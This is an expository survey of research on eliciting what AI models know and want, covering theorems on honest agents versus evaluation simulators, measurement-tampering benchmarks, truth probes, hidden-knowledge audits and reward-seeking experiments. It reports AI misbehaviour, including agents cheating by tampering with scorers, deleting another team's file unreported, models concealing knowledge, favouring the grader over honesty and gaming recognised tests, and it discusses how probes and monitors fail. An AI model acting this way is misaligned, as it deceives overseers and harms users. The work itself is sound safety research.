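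By Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers coincide when neither problem arises. Suppose the agent's observations determine Y. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent's model approaches the true one as its regret shrinks. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so once the agent is capable enough, its model must give that answer a probability above one half. From then on its best guess is always right, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The theorem relies on Richens and Everitt's assumptions, which suit question answering better than planning, because answering a question does not usually change what the question is about. The theorem does not apply if glass and diamond produce the same observations, however capable the agent becomes.

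Developers who always knew the truth could encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, because an agent pursuing the reward is most likely to get it by giving its best guess, even if that guess is sometimes wrong.

### An engineer who checks code

In practice, somebody has to judge the answers. Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and earns a reward whenever its label matches an engineer's. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always answers with what the evaluator would believe. The SmartVault's human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

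Suppose that 1% of the training examples contain a timing bug, and that the engineer approves 90% of these. An agent that recognizes the bug is rewarded 90% of the time if it labels the code correct, but only 10% of the time if it answers honestly and labels it incorrect. More generally, Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns as much reward as possible in every situation considered. A mistake is learnable if the agent can predict it well enough that its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random slips are not learnable in this sense. If the engineer hits the wrong key 5% of the time, the true label is still the best prediction of what the engineer will enter.

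The guarantee requires the agent to earn the maximum possible reward. In this example, an honest agent would lose an average of only 0.008 in reward per piece of code, compared with a reward of 1 for a matching label. Real training may not be precise enough to eliminate such a small loss, but it would still push the agent away from honesty.

Now suppose the developers discard every example that the engineer might get wrong:

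| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (in training) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug (in training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a hidden bug (only after training) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Both agents get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of cases used in training. Here one function rewards the true answer and the other rewards the engineer's answer. The two functions differ only when someone submits code with a bug that the engineer can't find.

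Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Unlike Theorem 5.1, this theorem describes a risk, which it does not quantify. The argument also applies to actions, as in Arbital's example, where training could not show whether the system had learned to pursue the apricot or the reward.

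### What could break the tie

The proof of Theorem 5.2 is short because it assumes indifference. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. Given this assumption, the proof only has to show that a dishonest agent with a perfect training record exists. The paper's abstract leaves the assumption out, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. Two methods can use the same feedback but tend to produce different agents, and the theorem rules out only methods that give the developers no reason to expect the honest one. In practice, this means that additional perfect feedback on the same kinds of case will not help.

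*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished system can't show which of two possible systems the developers have if both would behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. This can easily happen with systems that detect signs of a test and adjust their behaviour.

One way to break the tie is to look inside the model. Two agents can give the same answers but compute them differently, so a method that penalizes certain kinds of computation can score them differently. The penalties discussed for the SmartVault work this way, but each might favour the wrong reporter.

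Many networks fit the same examples, and training might also favor honest ones without anyone inspecting the model, perhaps because an evaluation simulator needs a detailed model of the engineer. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason not to rely on simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that simplicity fails here. Their flipped explanation adds only two minus signs, whereas a model of an engineer could add much more complexity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is an attempt to create a bias toward honest networks deliberately. It cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

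Experiments can test whether such a bias exists. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, including training on easy cases in the hope that models would answer hard ones well. No method did reliably well on all three of the realistic challenges they set, though combining methods sometimes helped.

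Developers could also extend training to the cases where the evaluator would have failed, for example by giving the engineer better tools for finding bugs. Under the theorem, a mistake on any possible distribution counts, but in practice the evaluator only has to be right about the cases the agent will meet. This is still hard if the agent is searching for plans nobody has thought of.

All these results about honesty assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about exactly one of them. Friedl and colleagues therefore set ontology mismatch aside, and acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question. In their framework, the developers can't be sure that the agent will use the right variable to answer a question about a diamond, even though the word "diamond"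 already picks out that variable in the agent's model.

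## Experiments on tampered measurements, hidden knowledge and learned goals

The theorem about feedback shows that a dishonest agent with a perfect training record can exist, but not how often training produces one. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the truth and can hide it from the method they are testing. They nearly always choose facts that people and the model represent with the same concepts, such as whether an object is in a list or whether a sum is right. Their experiments can therefore show whether a method picks the right variable from several candidates, but they reveal little about ontology mismatch, where the model may have no such variable.

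### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. "Measurement tampering" is their term for sensor tampering. They turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector then takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. Finally, the program makes three measurements: the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, the hardness of the hardest one, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". The diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the list.

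In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look right. The rock corresponds to the glass replica, and the rewritten functions to the looped recording.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for such actions and 76 hard ones. The easy ones never make the measurements look right when the diamond is gone, so the 5,000 trusted programs, which use only these, contain no successful tampering. The 20,000 untrusted programs use both kinds:

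| Measurements | Diamond | Share of untrusted programs |
|---|---|---|
| All three positive | In the vault (a real positive) | 40% |
| All three positive | Gone (a fake positive) | 10% |
| All three negative | Gone | 35% |
| Some positive, some negative | Almost always gone | 15% |

The predictor was a 350-million-parameter language model trained to predict the measurements from a program's text. A detection method could use the predictor, the programs, the measurements and the list of trusted programs, but it had no labels showing whether the diamond was still present in any untrusted program.

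The other three datasets have the same structure:

| Dataset | Good outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten version has three features that the condition calls for | Other conditions call for similar features |
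| Function correctness | A function does what its description says | Whether it passes its tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

These differ in how reliably the true answer is known. Running a vault program shows whether the list contains a Diamond object. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted the auditor's findings and supplied the "true" answers, so a method that does well on them has matched GPT-4's answer about a fictional bank balance.

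### Telling real successes from fake ones

Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranks a real positive above a fake one:

$$\text{score} = P\big(s(x_{\text{real}}) > s(x_{\text{fake}})\big)$$

Here s is the method's rating of a case, and the two cases are a real and a fake positive drawn at random. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also trained a probe on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on the score.

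One simple baseline is to train a model on the trusted cases alone. Another is to train a model to predict the measurements in all cases, in the hope that it will be less confident about the fake ones. The more elaborate methods are meant to make better use of what the predictor has learned.

The most successful of them uses cases where tampering seems to have partly failed: some measurements are positive and others negative, so something has probably interfered with them. The method trains a linear probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applies it to cases where every measurement is positive. A "dirtiness" probe is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives will resemble the trusted cases less than real positives do.

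Probing after concept erasure starts from the fact that real and fake positives have the same measurements. It finds the direction n in the predictor's internal state h that separates all-positive cases from the others, and removes it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot n)\,n$$

It then trains a probe on h′ using only trusted cases. Exclusion fine-tuning leaves out some of the untrusted cases when training the predictor's overall verdict. This is meant to make the verdict depend on a variable for the diamond and not on separate clues about tampering.

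On the vault, these four methods beat the simple baselines. The probe for evidence of tampering scored about 0.95, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap to the ceiling as small in one place and large in another. The other datasets were harder:

| Dataset | Result | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | Probe for evidence of tampering best, at 0.86; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
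| Text properties | Probe for evidence of tampering clearly better than the baselines | Well below |
| Function correctness | No method beat the simplest baselines | Well below, though the ceiling was itself low |

The poor results on function correctness may be weak evidence about the detection methods. The predictor was bad at predicting even the test results, so it may not have learned to tell which functions were wrong.

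A detector can score well and still leave a planner many ways to cheat. Roger and colleagues tried to set an alarm on the vault that would let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. At 3.8%, 76 of the 2,000 fake positives in the training data would get through. A planner that searches for high measurements has no reason to avoid those 76, and rewarding it for passing the alarm would give it a reason to look for more. The experiments did not test this, because the researchers wrote the tampering by hand and no planner was trying to evade detection.

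### What the probes had found

Roger and colleagues also tested a variant that replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The methods did about as well as before, which suggested to the researchers that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data and made little use of prior knowledge of Python. The probe may therefore track signs of tampering that are common in these templates, without anything in the predictor representing the diamond. But the methods also did about as well on programs built from hard templates left out of training, so the patterns were not specific to particular tricks.

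The most informative result about reference comes from a variant of the stories that added a passage stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering stopped working on this variant. It had apparently learned "the auditor would find evidence" instead of "someone tampered", since both fit the training cases, where the tampering had left evidence. This is a small-scale example of the human simulator in the SmartVault report, and it appeared once the text made the auditor's view easy to read. Training a whole model to predict the evidence, instead of adding a probe to the predictor, raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions.

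Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the probe for evidence of tampering, which scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They suspected that the scores had improved because of small differences in how the predictors were trained, and warned against comparing the two sets of results directly. Still, rerunning the same method raised the score on the stories by 0.10, which is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between methods.

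Their own method, ACE, addresses the choice between concepts more directly. It trains two classifiers to fit the trusted cases and to disagree more confidently on untrusted cases where they already disagree. In a test on pictures of birds, the type of bird usually matched the background, and the researchers labelled only the birds. Ordinary training produced classifiers that were 84.7% accurate about the bird and 63.1% about the background. With ACE, one classifier identified the bird with 92.8% accuracy and the other identified the background with 90.7% accuracy.

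On the vault, ACE scored within about 0.01 of the probe for evidence of tampering, without seeing any untrusted measurements. On the stories, it did less well than the probe but much better than the baselines. Someone still has to decide which of the two classifiers is about the diamond. Daniels and colleagues assumed that the agent never tampers when the diamond is safe, so whenever the classifiers disagree, the one that answers "no" must be right. This is a small working example of the kind of added assumption that Armstrong called for in 2017. It would fail if a thief tampered with the sensors but took nothing.

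### Probes for truth

Other researchers have tried to find out what a language model takes to be true without labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their probe reads the model's internal state for each and assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

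The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe can satisfy this condition without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, so a probe for whether the question mentions a banana satisfies the condition as well as a probe for truth. When the researchers randomly added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, the method found a probe for which word had been added. It could also find a probe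 for the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. The result is close to Putnam's argument, because in both cases consistency among sentences does not determine what they are about.

Labels help if they come from cases where the model is reliable. Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models on twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's cases and tested them on Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the model's scores on Alice's and Bob's cases, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. For example, if the model scored 0.95 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, recovering 89% of the difference would give the probe a score of about 0.87 on Bob's cases. A method for detecting unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful answers with a score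 of 0.95.

This is better evidence about reference than the results of Burns and colleagues, because the design separates what is true from what the model is about to write. A probe that had only found the model's next answer would fail on Bob's questions. But the models clearly had the relevant knowledge, since they had learned to answer the same questions correctly for Alice. The researchers had also tied the errors to an obvious cue, and the design did not require the model to know anything that people did not.

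A probe may also be detecting words about deception instead of deception itself. Researchers often get examples of deception by instructing a model to deceive, so the instruction appears in the text on which they test the probe. Gerard Boxo and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing deception-related text could cut a probe's score by 30%. On models fine-tuned to deceive without being told to, scores fell by as much as 40%, even after retraining the probes. A probe that relies on words such as "lie" in the prompt is tracking the experimenter's wording, which will be absent when a planner tampers on its own initiative.

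### Secrets and translators

In October 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues tested whether an auditor could uncover knowledge that a model was concealing. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. In one family, the models answered as though the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. Another language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret from the output of each technique being tested.

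In most settings, the best technique was to write the beginning of an answer and let the model continue, without reading its internal state. This often produced the secret. Techniques that did read the internal state also improved on simple baselines. The experiment shows that a variable can affect a model's behaviour while the model's answers about it are false, as in the SmartVault. The task was easier than the SmartVault in one respect, because the secrets were ordinary words and facts that an auditor could recognize once they appeared.

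Several recent tools translate models' internal states into language. Anthropic describes activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, as language models that answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed the oracles and tested them on four tasks. The oracles did at least as well as earlier techniques for reading internals on all four, and were the best technique of any kind on three. They could also report information that a model had gained from fine-tuning and that wasn't in the prompt, although nobody had trained them on activations from fine-tuned models.

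An activation oracle is a reporter in the sense of the SmartVault report, and in principle it has the same weakness. The tests show that it can generalize to secrets that researchers have planted and can check, but not how it would answer if the activations contained a fact that no person could recognize.

Natural language autoencoders approach the problem without a list of questions. They learn to compress a model's internal states into text and then reconstruct the states from that text. Anthropic trained its model Claude in this way to translate its internal states into readable text. Successful reconstruction is some evidence that the text carries information about the state, but it doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. A model that used "diamond" for every shiny object could reconstruct the state just as well.

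A third kind of tool, the Jacobian lens, reads the concepts at a model's intermediate layers by estimating how small changes there would affect its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states and mostly ignores groups that give noisy readings. In their preliminary tests, it was better at revealing the latent variables a model uses partway through its reasoning. The lens displays a state as words from the model's vocabulary. This is convenient if the model's concepts match ours, but a concept with no English word could at best appear as an odd mixture of words.

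In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. It now concentrates on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

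One reason for the change is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### Which variable does training make a model pursue?

A simple way to test what goal a model has learned, as distinct from what it knows, is to separate two things that always occurred together in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Training had rewarded getting the coin and reaching the end equally, so moving the coin showed which goal the agent had learned. The test worked because the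 researchers could see the coin and could think of the other goal the agent might have learned.

Present-day agents give many opportunities to observe something similar. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published the results of a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios, each an ordinary task in which the agent could cheat. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

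| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread shows that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. But we can't tell from the rates why an agent cheats. It may have misunderstood what counted as free space, or it may have understood and wanted the score. A low rate also doesn't show that an agent pursues what its users want, since an agent that cared only about its score would behave well too if it expected cheating to be caught.

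In training, an automated process called a grader scores a model's outputs. As in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, good behaviour in training fits both a model that wants the grader's approval and one that shares its developers' aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by changing what a model believed about the grader.

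They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model follows the leadership, the copy trained on documents in which the leadership wants the task finished should break the promise more often. If it follows the grader, the other copy should break it more often.

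The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These were the rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

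The late version followed the grader much more strongly, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The early version's rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its earlier level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

A broader test used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly favored the grader's preference over the user's or the developer's as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described only a conflict between users and developers, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised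 the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These are the most direct results so far on whether training makes a model pursue the reward signal or what the signal was meant to measure. They show that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour, which a correlation or a probe could not show. They don't locate the responsible variable inside the network or establish whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The training also lacked safety measures, so the results are not estimates for the released o3. Nor do they test ontology mismatch, because the model has the same idea of a kept promise or a double quotation mark as we do. Such a test would need a model whose notion of a promise, for example, differed from ours.

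Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can reveal that the scenario is a test. When they showed some models a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences, the models recognized that they were being tested. One chose the user's preference and explained that graders would reward this choice.
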